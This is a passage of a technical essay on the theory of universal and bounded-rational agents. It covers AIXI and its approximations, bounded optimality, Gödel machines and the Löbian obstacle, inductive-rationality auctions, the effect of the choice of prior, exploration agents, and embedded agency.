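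AIQI is also weaker than AIXI at learning from a history that another policy produced. AIXI can learn from such a history, and it is self-optimising whenever some policy is. AIQI learns how much reward the other policy collects after each action, not how much AIQI could collect itself. The paper gives a class of environments in which AIQI fails when it learns from such a history, although a self-optimising policy exists.

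### Approximations that run on a computer

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published a Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI that was practical enough to run. It replaces the universal prior with context tree weighting, an efficient method of averaging over models that predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones. To plan, it samples possible futures rather than considering them all. As a result, it can model a much smaller range of environments than AIXI. Katayama points out that the method essentially stores a table, which cannot generalise. For example, if a reward arrives every thousandth cycle and nothing else changes, a model that uses only the last 20 symbols cannot predict it (derived from the definitions).

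Later researchers used the same components to test new agents. Catt and colleagues compared approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI, both using context tree weighting and sampled planning. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two. The paper on AIQI also reports experiments with a computable approximation. Such experiments can show that an idea works on small problems, but the theorems about the ideal agents do not apply to the approximations.

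The table compares agents and predictors with proven guarantees. AIXItl is the only computable agent in it with an explicit bound on time per cycle, but its guarantee concerns programs' claims about their own expected reward.

| Agent or predictor | Computability | Guarantee | Comparison class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | not computable, and in general not limit computable | highest value under the universal prior | all policies |
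| AIXI within ε | limit computable | value within ε of the highest | all policies |
| AIXItl | computable, order 2^l · t steps per cycle after the setup | claim at least as high after every history | programs within l and t that have a short enough proof |
| UCAI | computable with probability 1, no time bound | highest value under a slightly perturbed prior over environments that always respond | all policies |
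| Predictor based on S_Kt | computable to any accuracy, in doubly exponential time | extra loss of at most order √(n log n) | the predictor that knows the true probabilities, if they can be estimated in polynomial time |
| Self-AIXI | not computable for the class of all computable environments | value approaches AIXI's on average, under an unproved assumption | AIXI |
| AIQI | not computable for the class of all computable environments | shortfall eventually at most ε | the best policy for each environment in the class |

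## Which other approaches prove optimality under limited computation?

AIXItl competes with every program within its length and time limits, in every computable environment, but its guarantee concerns the programs' own estimates of future reward. Guarantees about the reward an agent actually collects are easier to prove for a narrower question. One approach limits the tasks, another compares an agent only with its own possible rewrites, and a third uses tests instead of proofs about future reward.

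### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) starts from the fact that thinking takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end will choose the right move, but perhaps 10^50 times too late. An agent that always makes the best possible move on time is therefore not one that any real machine can run. Russell and Subramanian look for the best program instead of the best move. For a machine M and a set of environments E with known probabilities, a program is bounded optimal if it solves

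```
l_opt  =  argmax  V(l, M, E)
          l in L_M
```

Here L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l. Utility measures how good the resulting course of events is, as total reward does for AIXI. Slow computation lowers utility because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess against grandmasters, so a bounded-optimal program exists. Unlike AIXItl, this program belongs to the class of programs it is compared with, and they are compared by their results. Finding it is difficult, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify the best chess program.

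They do find it for a much simpler agent, which has to sort each letter into a bin before the next arrives. The agent has several rules for reading an address. Each has a known running time and a known quality, which is the expected reward of the action it recommends. The agent runs its rules in a fixed order and, at the deadline, follows the best rule that has finished. If the deadline is known, the best program is the best rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of rules may do better, because a quick rule provides an answer in case the deadline comes early.

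Suppose three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds. Running the first rule and then the second gives a quality of 0.2 from second 2 to second 7 and 0.5 after that, so the expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slowest rule alone gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In Russell and Subramanian's model of a sorting facility, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single rule at around six letters a minute, on the same machine.

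The agent can also learn its rules from experience. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε' of the truth, the resulting program is probably within ε + 2ε' of the optimum.

### Unknown deadlines and faster machines

Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for more complicated agents, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker version. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a constant k such that l, on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well as any other program on the original machine:

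```
V*(l, kM, n)  ≥  V*(l', M, n)     for every program l' and every n > n_0
```

V* is a program's lowest value across environments of complexity n in the class. The constant k must be the same for all rivals, whereas in Levin search the factor grows as 2^l, where l is the length of the rival program. An average-case version uses the expected value over the class instead.

This slack allows a single program to handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a time limit of 1 second, then the best ones for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, until the deadline arrives. Suppose the deadline arrives after t seconds and a rival has a program designed for exactly that time. The first time limit on the list that is at least t is less than 2t. The programs up to and including that limit take less than 4t seconds in total, so a machine four times as fast completes them in time. The same doubling produced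 a factor of about 4 in Hutter's fastest algorithm.

With the three rules above, the schedule runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule, which is the best of the three. On the faster machine the 7-second rule finishes after 11/4 = 2.75 seconds, while no program on the original machine can get a result from it before second 7. If the programs for the individual deadlines are only asymptotically optimal, the factor 4 is multiplied by the largest of their constants. The agent must also know when to stop. A signal at the deadline is enough, but if each second of thinking is penalized, the agent needs to be told what quality to aim for.

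The construction assumes that someone has supplied a good program for each deadline, which requires a known class of tasks. The definitions do not help for the class of all computable environments (the rest of this paragraph is derived from them). Some environments never give reward, so every program has a worst-case value of 0 and counts as asymptotically bounded optimal. The average-case version needs a prior, and under the universal prior the values being compared are incomputable, which is why AIXItl relies on proven claims.

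Russell and Subramanian's agent acts on an external world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) contrasts it with agents that are part of their environment.

### The Gödel machine

Russell and Subramanian leave the choice of program to a designer. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, leaves it to the agent. A Gödel machine starts with any program for acting in its environment, such as an ordinary learning method, and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement, called the target theorem:

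```
utility of switching to the new program now  >  utility of continuing with the current code
```

When it finds one, the machine makes the switch. The new program may rewrite all of the software, including the proof searcher.

Continuing with the current code includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for every rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem follows directly, and states that if the axioms are consistent, starting any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Consistency is slightly too weak an assumption, because a consistent system can still prove false statements if its axioms are wrong about the world. The theorem needs axioms that imply only true statements.

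An example derived from the target theorem shows how the comparison accounts for later rewrites. Suppose that the machine has 1,000 cycles left and receives a reward of 1 per cycle. After another 100 cycles, its searcher would find a rewrite that raises the reward to 3 per cycle. A rewrite available now would double the reward to 2 but delete the searcher, for a total of 2,000. Waiting would bring 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, so the target theorem for this rewrite is false. A second available rewrite would also double the reward but leave the searcher running. It would bring 200 + 2,700 = 2,900, so its target theorem is true.

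The machine doesn't need to calculate these totals. For the second rewrite, it only needs to prove that the searcher will find the same later improvements at the same times. Schmidhuber makes the same point about a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine. He expects the machine to often keep its proof searcher and only speed up parts of it.

The proofs require a utility function written as a formula and axioms that specify how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what software it starts with, which events bring reward, and what is known about the environment. The axioms can assume little about the environment, for example only that it follows some computable probability law. A machine can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own code. Because real hardware makes errors, Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic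 version should reason probabilistically about its own operations.

AIXItl, by contrast, has a fixed proof searcher and must finish its setup, however long that takes. Schmidhuber considers a Gödel machine whose initial program is AIXItl, in an environment where the best plan is to press a lever repeatedly. If the axioms describe the lever, there may be a short proof that the machine should abandon the setup and start pressing. In the earlier example with proofs of 100 bits, abandoning the setup would save 400 million years.

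But a Gödel machine may never rewrite itself. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions no target theorem has a proof, and in other cases the shortest proof may take longer to find than the machine's lifetime. The machine then runs its initial program for its whole lifetime, however poor that program is. The Global Optimality Theorem still holds, because it applies only to rewrites that the machine carries out. It therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance or compare the machine with other agents.

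Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. He underestimates testing, since engineers constantly adopt improvements they have tested but can't prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. Its coding agents modify their own code, and the system tests the new versions on programming tasks and keeps an archive of the usable ones to build on.

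### The Löbian obstacle

A rewrite that changes how the machine reasons raises a further problem. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that its action will achieve its goal, and it wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent cannot predict exactly what the successor will do, only that the successor will first prove that its action achieves the goal. To conclude that the goal will be achieved, the agent needs the general principle that whatever these axioms prove is true.

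Löb's theorem rules this out. If a formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. A system that proved the principle for every statement S would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove the principle for every S, and the agent cannot approve a successor on this basis even if the successor's code is identical to its own. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent considering a change to its code cannot even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

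This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. One response is to choose a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. But each generation could then prove less than the one before. Careless attempts to avoid the obstacle can make an agent trust its successors too much. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a procrastination paradox, in which faulty reasoning about later versions of itself lets an agent put off an important task forever.

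Schmidhuber argues that a proof of a target theorem covers all later rewrites that the present one leads to. If the axioms are true, this is correct for any proof the machine finds, but the machine may not be able to find one. In the example above, the rewrite that leaves the searcher unchanged poses little difficulty, because both alternatives rely on the same later proofs and the machine only has to compare the two. A rewrite that installs a different searcher may lead to changes the old searcher would never have made, and the machine would need some reason, derived from the target theorem, to accept them.

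The same obstacle can arise for AIXItl (this paragraph is derived from Löb's theorem and the definitions). If a candidate justifies its claims by searching for proofs in each cycle, the proof of VA has to establish that any claim the candidate proves is true. If the candidate uses AIXItl's own axioms, no general argument for this is available. A candidate can find only finitely many proofs in t steps, so a proof of VA could deal with them one by one, but it might be far longer than l_P. A candidate avoids the problem if it uses weaker axioms that AIXItl's system can prove sound, or if it adds up rewards from environment programs without relying on proofs.

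Later authors have tried to change the agent's reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include sentences that refer to themselves, and presents two logics that avoid this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents preserve their properties from one version to the next, but the paper sketches first results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that a self-modifying program supply a proof with each modification, so that properties of the whole system remain provable.

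### Promises that experience can test

An agent can also judge a source of advice by its results, without proving anything about it. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, each time choosing from finitely many options and receiving a reward between 0 and 1. One decision might be between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. With unlimited computation, the agent would calculate the digit. An agent that cannot predict such digits better than chance should take the 0.6, and the theory requires it to learn this from a series of similar bets.

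The agent considers a set of hypotheses, for example all programs within some limit on computing time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent makes its own choice and its own estimate of the reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
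- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The total by which the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

An agent can satisfy the first condition alone by always estimating 0, even if it chooses badly. Coverage prevents this by requiring the agent to estimate at least as much as any hypothesis whose promised rewards are achieved. The agent must then earn that much to avoid overestimating.

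Suppose that in every round, choosing Safe gives a reward of 0.6 and choosing Risky gives 0.2. One hypothesis recommends Safe and promises 0.6, while a second recommends Risky and promises 0.9 (the example is derived from the definitions). The first hypothesis always delivers the reward it promises, so the agent's estimate can be below 0.6 in only finitely many rounds. The agent's average reward must then approach 0.6, which is possible only if it chooses Safe in almost every round. The second hypothesis promises more than 0.6, so the agent must keep testing it forever, and each test adds 0.7 to that hypothesis's total shortfall. These tests must become so rare that they don't affect the agent's average reward.

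Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

If the honest hypothesis is number 1, it pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back. The boastful hypothesis, as number 2, has to save slightly more than 0.6 to win a round, and then loses about 0.4. With this allowance it wins about eight of the first million rounds, so the agent loses about 3 out of a possible 600,000 in reward (derived from the construction).

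The agent's computing time can be only slightly greater than that of its hypotheses. If the hypotheses need on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) · q(t), where q grows without limit but as slowly as desired. The corresponding overhead for AIXItl is a factor of 2^l. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, their agent cannot belong to the same class as its hypotheses.

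The small overhead comes with a long wait before a good hypothesis can win an auction (the figures here are derived from the construction). Suppose an excellent hypothesis is tenth on the list and the highest competing bid is 0.5. With the allowance above, the hypothesis would need about 10^21 rounds to save enough to win its first auction. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) would reduce the wait to about 600 rounds, but the boastful hypothesis in the earlier example would then win about 1,250 of the first million rounds instead of eight. A hypothesis that is a 20-bit program may be at about position one million on the list, and would wait far longer.

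Nevertheless, if in every round some option is guaranteed to give at least a certain reward, and a fast program can identify both the option and the amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. In the hash game, for example, a hypothesis that recommends button 1 and predicts a reward of a dollar is always right. The agent will therefore press 1 in almost every round, without having to prove that any string is a genuine code (derived from the theorem). A similar theorem shows that the agent learns to value rewards at their average when no program within a suitable time limit can predict them, as may be the case for distant digits of π.

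| | AIXItl | Boundedly rational inductive agent |
|---|---|---|
| A program's number refers to | all reward up to the horizon | the reward in the current round |
| Check on the number | a proof for every possible history, before the first action | tests in the rounds that actually occur |
| Excluded programs | valid ones without a short enough proof | those outside the chosen class |
| Guarantee | claims at least as high in every cycle | average reward, only in the limit |

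The theory avoids the diagonal argument because it does not define rewards for options the agent did not take. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the first option always gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. The agent learns to choose the first option because it always receives 0 when it chooses the second. In the full diagonal environment, the agent receives 0 forever and still satisfies both conditions, since every promise of a positive reward fails when tested (derived from the definitions).

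The conditions also leave much of the agent's behaviour open. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two agents that meet the conditions can learn to cooperate when they play each other. More generally, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. Oesterheld and colleagues note that bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design. Their own agents can be built for any suitable class of hypotheses, but behave reasonably only in the limit.

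The agent considers only the reward of the current decision, not its effect on later ones. In the earlier game of Prepare and Collect, preparing brings no reward in the same round, so an agent may almost never prepare and still meet both conditions. The requirement to test hypotheses can also make the agent lose all future reward. Suppose that Safe gives a reward of 0.6 in every round, while a third option ends all future reward. A hypothesis that always recommends the third option and promises 1 would repeatedly exceed the agent's estimate. The agent can meet the coverage condition only by following the recommendation at least once, after which it earns nothing. An agent that always chose Safe would earn 0.6 in every round, but it would not count as rational under this theory (both examples are derived from the definitions).

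## How far do the results depend on the choice of prior?

The guarantees for AIXI and AIXItl refer to value under the universal prior, whose weights depend on the lengths of programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. The theory represents the language by a reference machine, a universal Turing machine that can imitate every other Turing machine. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", although its definition leaves the reference machine open. In 2015 he and Leike showed that the choice of reference machine can determine almost everything AIXI does.

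### Why a predictor recovers from a bad prior

One universal machine can run another's programs if each program starts with a translator. According to *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), adding the translator multiplies each program's probability by a constant factor of 2^-n, where n is the translator's length in bits.

The translator's length does no lasting harm to prediction. On a deterministic sequence, the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. A 1,000-bit translator therefore raises this limit by at most 1,000 errors, even if the sequence is infinite.

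A predictor sees the next bit whether or not its prediction was correct, so programs that predicted the wrong bit lose weight. An agent doesn't see the results of actions it never tries, so a prior that wrongly makes an action look disastrous can stop the agent from ever trying it and correcting the error.

### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter formally prove this weakness. They construct a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI follows a policy chosen in advance because it expects no further reward if it deviates. The version below resembles the one in Leike's thesis, and its numbers are derived from the construction.

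For the policy that always goes Left, we can write a guarded copy of each environment program. The copy behaves like the original as long as the agent goes Left, but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first does anything else. We then define a language in which each guarded copy needs one extra bit and each original program needs eight extra bits. This language can still express every computable environment, so it is universal, but each guarded copy has 128 times the weight of its original.

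Suppose that Left really pays 0.3 in every cycle and Right pays 0.9, and that the prior in the old language already rates both correctly. In the new language, the expected rewards per cycle are

```
Left:    128/129 × 0.3  +  1/129 × 0.3  =  0.3
Right:   128/129 × 0    +  1/129 × 0.9  ≈  0.007
```

AIXI goes Left and receives 0.3. The guarded copies and the originals predicted this reward equally well, so the ratio of their weights is still 128 to 1 after a million cycles. A single reward of 0.9 for going Right would refute every guarded copy, but AIXI never goes Right.

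Leike and Hutter prove that, for every computable policy and every ε > 0, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as the policy's expected value under the original prior stays above ε. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for every deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one.

The choice of prior matters even in simple tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior also gets only a third right, which is worse than random guessing. The bound on prediction errors does not prevent this, because AIXI follows the policy to avoid future punishment, whatever it expects the next bit to be. With a horizon of one cycle, future punishment does not count and AIXI predicts well.

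A second construction, the indifference prior, makes all policies equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles. If the two actions are Left and Right, its language contains 2^m equally long versions of each environment program, one for each set of cycles in which the actions are swapped. Every policy earns the same average reward across these versions, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural, because all its programs are longer than m bits and a longer lifetime requires a different language.

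### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure, a policy's value at the start, has the same dependence because the prior supplies its weights:

```
score(policy)  =   Σ   w(environment) · V(policy, environment)
              environments
```

With rewards scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. An agent that plans just as well but minimises reward gets the lowest score.

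With a different prior, AIXI can score within any chosen ε of the minimum score. Leike and Hutter show this by taking a computable policy that scores near the minimum and using a dogmatic prior to make AIXI imitate it. They can also keep AIXI unchanged and choose a measure under which it scores at most ε, while other policies score at least 1 − ε. This measure gives nearly all its weight to a HeavenHell environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a measure under which it scores within ε of the maximum.

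Even with a fixed prior, an agent can score high without much intelligence by looking up AIXI's first actions in a table. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99, the rewards after cycle 459 carry less than 1% of the total weight. If the environment has two possible responses per cycle, the table needs about 10^138 entries (derived from the theorem). No general procedure could fill in the table, but it is still a computable policy because it is finite.

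Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but every policy satisfies it. Suppose a rival does at least as well as some policy in every environment and better in one. The two must then act differently after some history. Say the policy goes Left and the rival goes Right. An environment program can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent goes Left, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works for every policy, even an incomputable one, because the environment program has to store only one finite history and one action.

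### AIXItl under the same priors

Leike states that AIXItl inherits both problems. It inherits the dogmatic prior's problem because a valid claim cannot exceed a program's value under that prior (the calculations here are derived from the definitions). In the example with 0.3 and 0.9, a candidate that goes Right can claim at most 0.007 per cycle, after all claims are divided by the same total weight. A candidate that keeps going Left is worth 0.3. AIXItl will therefore go Left if such a candidate can justify a claim of just 2.4% of its true value.

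If no candidate that goes Left can justify even that much, AIXItl may go Right and receive 0.9, which refutes the guarded copies. Weak proofs could therefore accidentally free AIXItl from a dogmatic prior. Theorem 14 holds in either case, so we cannot use it to tell a good reference machine from a bad one.

Leike's Gödel prior, under which no candidate passes the proof search, works differently. In each cycle, his reference machine spends some steps looking for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. If it finds one, it replaces every program's claim with 2, which is invalid because no value can exceed 1. If the axioms are consistent, this never happens, and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But a proof that any program's claims are valid would also prove that no contradiction will be found, and consistent axioms cannot prove their own consistency. Even the program that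 always claims 0 is therefore excluded. It would pass if an ordinary machine ran the candidates and Leike's machine only defined the prior (derived from the construction).

### A standard without a prior

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a reference machine. They regard weak asymptotic optimality as the only remaining criterion that is neither trivial nor dependent on this choice. In symbols, the strong and weak versions that Lattimore and Hutter defined are:

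```
strong:   V*(h_n) − V(h_n)  →  0                       as n → ∞
weak:     (1/n) · Σ  [ V*(h_t) − V(h_t) ]  →  0        as n → ∞
                 t≤n
```

V is the agent's value in the actual environment after history h, and V\* is the best value any policy could achieve from there. No prior appears in either condition.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his proof applies to every universal prior. In his environment, one action gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. The other starts an unrewarded detour that is so long that its total value is at most 1/t if it begins in cycle t. Suppose the environment's program has 5 bits and therefore a weight of 1/32. AIXI's best expected value is then always at least 1/64, because it could stay and receive 1/2 in this environment. AIXI must eventually stop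 taking detours, because if it took them forever, its estimates of their value would become accurate and fall below 1/64, and it would then choose to stay.

AIXI therefore eventually makes its last detour. Another computable environment is identical until then, but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for the action AIXI no longer tries. AIXI keeps receiving 1/2, so it falls short by 1/2 forever. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as naturally ceasing to explore once it is sufficiently certain about its environment, but Orseau's proof shows that this certainty can be mistaken.

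Lattimore and Hutter use a similar argument against every deterministic agent. Suppose Up gives a reward of 1/2 and Down gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making runs of 29 consecutive Downs, since each run loses too much reward. In a second environment, every Down after such a run gives a reward of 1, but the agent never discovers this.

For some ways of discounting, a deterministic agent cannot achieve even the weak version. If the reward in cycle k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), an agent in cycle 1,000 gives half of its remaining weight to rewards after cycle 2,000. To find out whether a long run of apparently bad actions eventually leads to high rewards, it may have to explore for as many cycles as it has already completed. It would have to do this repeatedly, so its average loss would not go to zero.

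### Agents that never stop exploring

An agent that explores at random can keep exploring forever and still eventually act well. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t in cycle t, it explores only about 14 times on average in the first million cycles, but it never stops. The agents below use this idea or add exploration to AIXI in another way.

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
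| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | random bursts that start with probability 1/t and last log t cycles | weak version, in deterministic computable environments with geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | adds phases of exploration to AIXI | weak version, if the horizon grows slowly enough |
| Thompson sampling | draws an environment at random by current weight, follows its best policy for a while, then draws again | expected shortfall shrinks to zero |
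| Inq | explores more often when it expects to learn more | strong version, with a bounded horizon |

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors. In the example with Left and Right, each draw has a 1 in 129 chance of selecting an original program instead of a guarded copy. The agent therefore goes Right after about 129 draws on average, and one reward of 0.9 ends the dogma (derived from the construction).

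Inq, the agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed, considers "expeditions" of every length. An expedition is a plan for the next m cycles that maximises the expected change in the weights of the environments. Inq follows it with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a limit that falls as m grows. If the prior has finite entropy, Inq has only finite uncertainty to resolve, so it gradually explores less often. Under the dogmatic prior, Inq expects to gain about 0.07 bits of information by going Right. This figure does not shrink while Inq goes Left, so Inq will eventually try Right (derived from the definitions).

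The guarantees hold for every prior that gives the true environment positive weight, though Inq also requires the prior to have finite entropy. The prior still affects how long the agent takes to behave well. If the original programs were 1,000 bits longer than the guarded copies, Thompson sampling would need about 10^301 draws to try Right (derived from the construction). *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that the criterion also does not count reward lost to a trap.

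An agent that explores in order to be optimal in the limit can also lose a great deal of reward on average. Leike gives an example with a row of levers. One safe lever always gives slightly less than 1, one other lever gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 levers besides the safe one, the safe one gives 0.99, and the agent has 1,000 cycles. AIXI would pull the safe lever every time and get 10 less in total than if it had always pulled the best lever. Thompson sampling would search for the best lever and get about 500 less.

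None of these agents is computable for the class of all computable environments. But Lattimore and Hutter note that theirs is computable, given a source of random numbers, if every environment in the class is computable and a program can list them all. Environments with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards form such a class. For agents with limited computation, this result is more useful than the theorems about all computable environments, though it doesn't bound computing time.

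### The search for a natural reference machine

The bad priors would matter much less if one reference machine were clearly the right one. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find such a machine. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the translators, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists.

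Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some familiar machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone must then choose the familiar machine. The test may also fail to exclude dogmatic priors. By their calculation, translating into the dogmatic language takes about 7 bits for ε = 1/128. In the other direction, the translator mainly needs descriptions of the familiar machine, the policy and ε, and "always go Left" takes very few bits to describe (derived from their formulas).

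*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how to encode Turing machines as strings. It argues that people can agree more easily on a natural encoding than on a natural machine, but concedes that this does not solve the problem.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turns the Legg-Hutter measure into a practical test, which requires choosing a reference machine. It considers machines that already include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, but uses a very simple one for its first experiments. It predicts that AIXI will score highly on any machine if agents can train on sample environments before the test. It follows from the construction of a dogmatic AIXI that this training would help it only if the samples showed departures from its policy being rewarded. The agent would not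 make these departures itself, but it could learn from another policy's history that contained them.

### Is every claim about software subjective?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes the dependence on a reference machine to a wider mistake, the idea of a software mind, which he calls "computational dualism" after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He writes an agent's performance as f3(f2(f1)), where f1 is the software, f2 is the interpreter that runs it and f3 is the world in which the agent succeeds or fails. He argues that a claim about f1 alone is subjective because a different interpreter could make the same software behave differently. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) repeats the argument and calls such measures of intelligence "highly subjective".

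The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the reference machine defines the weights in the agent's prior and is not the hardware that runs the agent. Two different computers that correctly run AIXItl with the same prior and bounds will produce the same actions, whereas changing the reference machine changes AIXItl's own program. This follows from the definitions. Leike and Hutter's theorems therefore show that performance depends on the prior, but they do not support the broader claim about hardware.

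Bennett's alternative describes the agent as part of its environment and drops the preference for short programs. A task consists of inputs and correct outputs, which a system expresses in a finite vocabulary fixed by its physical form. Among the policies that fit the examples so far, the system should choose the weakest, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. If one policy is compatible with 8 statements in the vocabulary and another with 4, the system chooses the first, even if it takes longer to describe. Bennett cites proofs that this rule gives the best chance of generalising to new cases.

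Those proofs assume that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. Bennett defends this by arguing that the environment does not favor any goal over another, but a uniform distribution is still a prior, and it changes with the vocabulary. He also derives an upper bound on intelligence by choosing the best vocabulary as well as the weakest policy, and concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than earlier theories suggest. But the bound concerns how efficiently a system learns a task, and a system could learn a harmful task efficiently. Bennett concedes that no physical system can reach the bound, because every system we can build has a finite vocabulary.

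## Do the results hold for an agent that is part of its environment?

The results so far assume that the agent computes outside its environment, affects it only through its actions, and can take as long as it needs to choose each action without the environment changing. A physical computer, however, takes time to choose an action, gives off heat, and keeps its program in memory that others may be able to read or change. An agent whose computation is physically part of its environment is called an embedded agent.

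Computation time alone can reverse the ranking of two agents (derived from the definitions). With l = 30 and t = 1,000,000, AIXItl takes up to about 10^15 steps per cycle, while each of its rivals takes at most a million. Hutter's model counts either computation as one cycle. If the environment instead moves on after every million steps, a rival can act about a billion times before AIXItl chooses its first action. Bounded optimality accounts for such delays, but Theorem 14 does not.

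### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In 2003 Yudkowsky told the artificial general intelligence (AGI) mailing list that he knew of a problem on which a human would outperform AIXItl. He described the problem as intuitively fair and physically possible, with reward as the only measure of success. Legg guessed that it involved statements like Gödel's, which are true but unprovable in a given formal system, with a reward for each correct answer. Yudkowsky said it did not. He expected AIXItl to do far better than humans on such questions, because it would learn from the rewards whatever method the examiner used to mark the answers.

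His own problem was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player faces an exact copy of itself. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, suppose that the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0.

One contestant is a human mind that runs as a program within the limits t and l. It knows that its copy has the same information and thinks in the same way, so the two will make the same choice. The only possible payoffs are 3 each or 1 each, so it cooperates.

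The other contestant is AIXItl. Its copy takes on the order of 2^l · t steps per cycle, while each candidate program has only t, so no candidate can run the copy to see what it will do. AIXItl also cannot directly represent that its opponent is a copy of itself. An environment program takes AIXItl's action as input and calculates the opponent's action separately. Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. An agent that reasons this way defects, as does its copy, and over 100 rounds it earns 100 while the human earns 300.

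Yudkowsky called the principle behind the human's choice the Golden Law. Under this principle, an agent should evaluate an action as the output of its decision process wherever that process runs, not just in one body. This resembles "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's argument that equally rational players should cooperate because they will reach the same conclusion. Wei Dai, another member of the list, objected that game theorists do not generally accept superrationality. Yudkowsky replied with Dai's own definition of expected utility, which weights each state of the world by its probability if the agent chooses the action. Against an exact copy, the other player cooperates with probability 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects.

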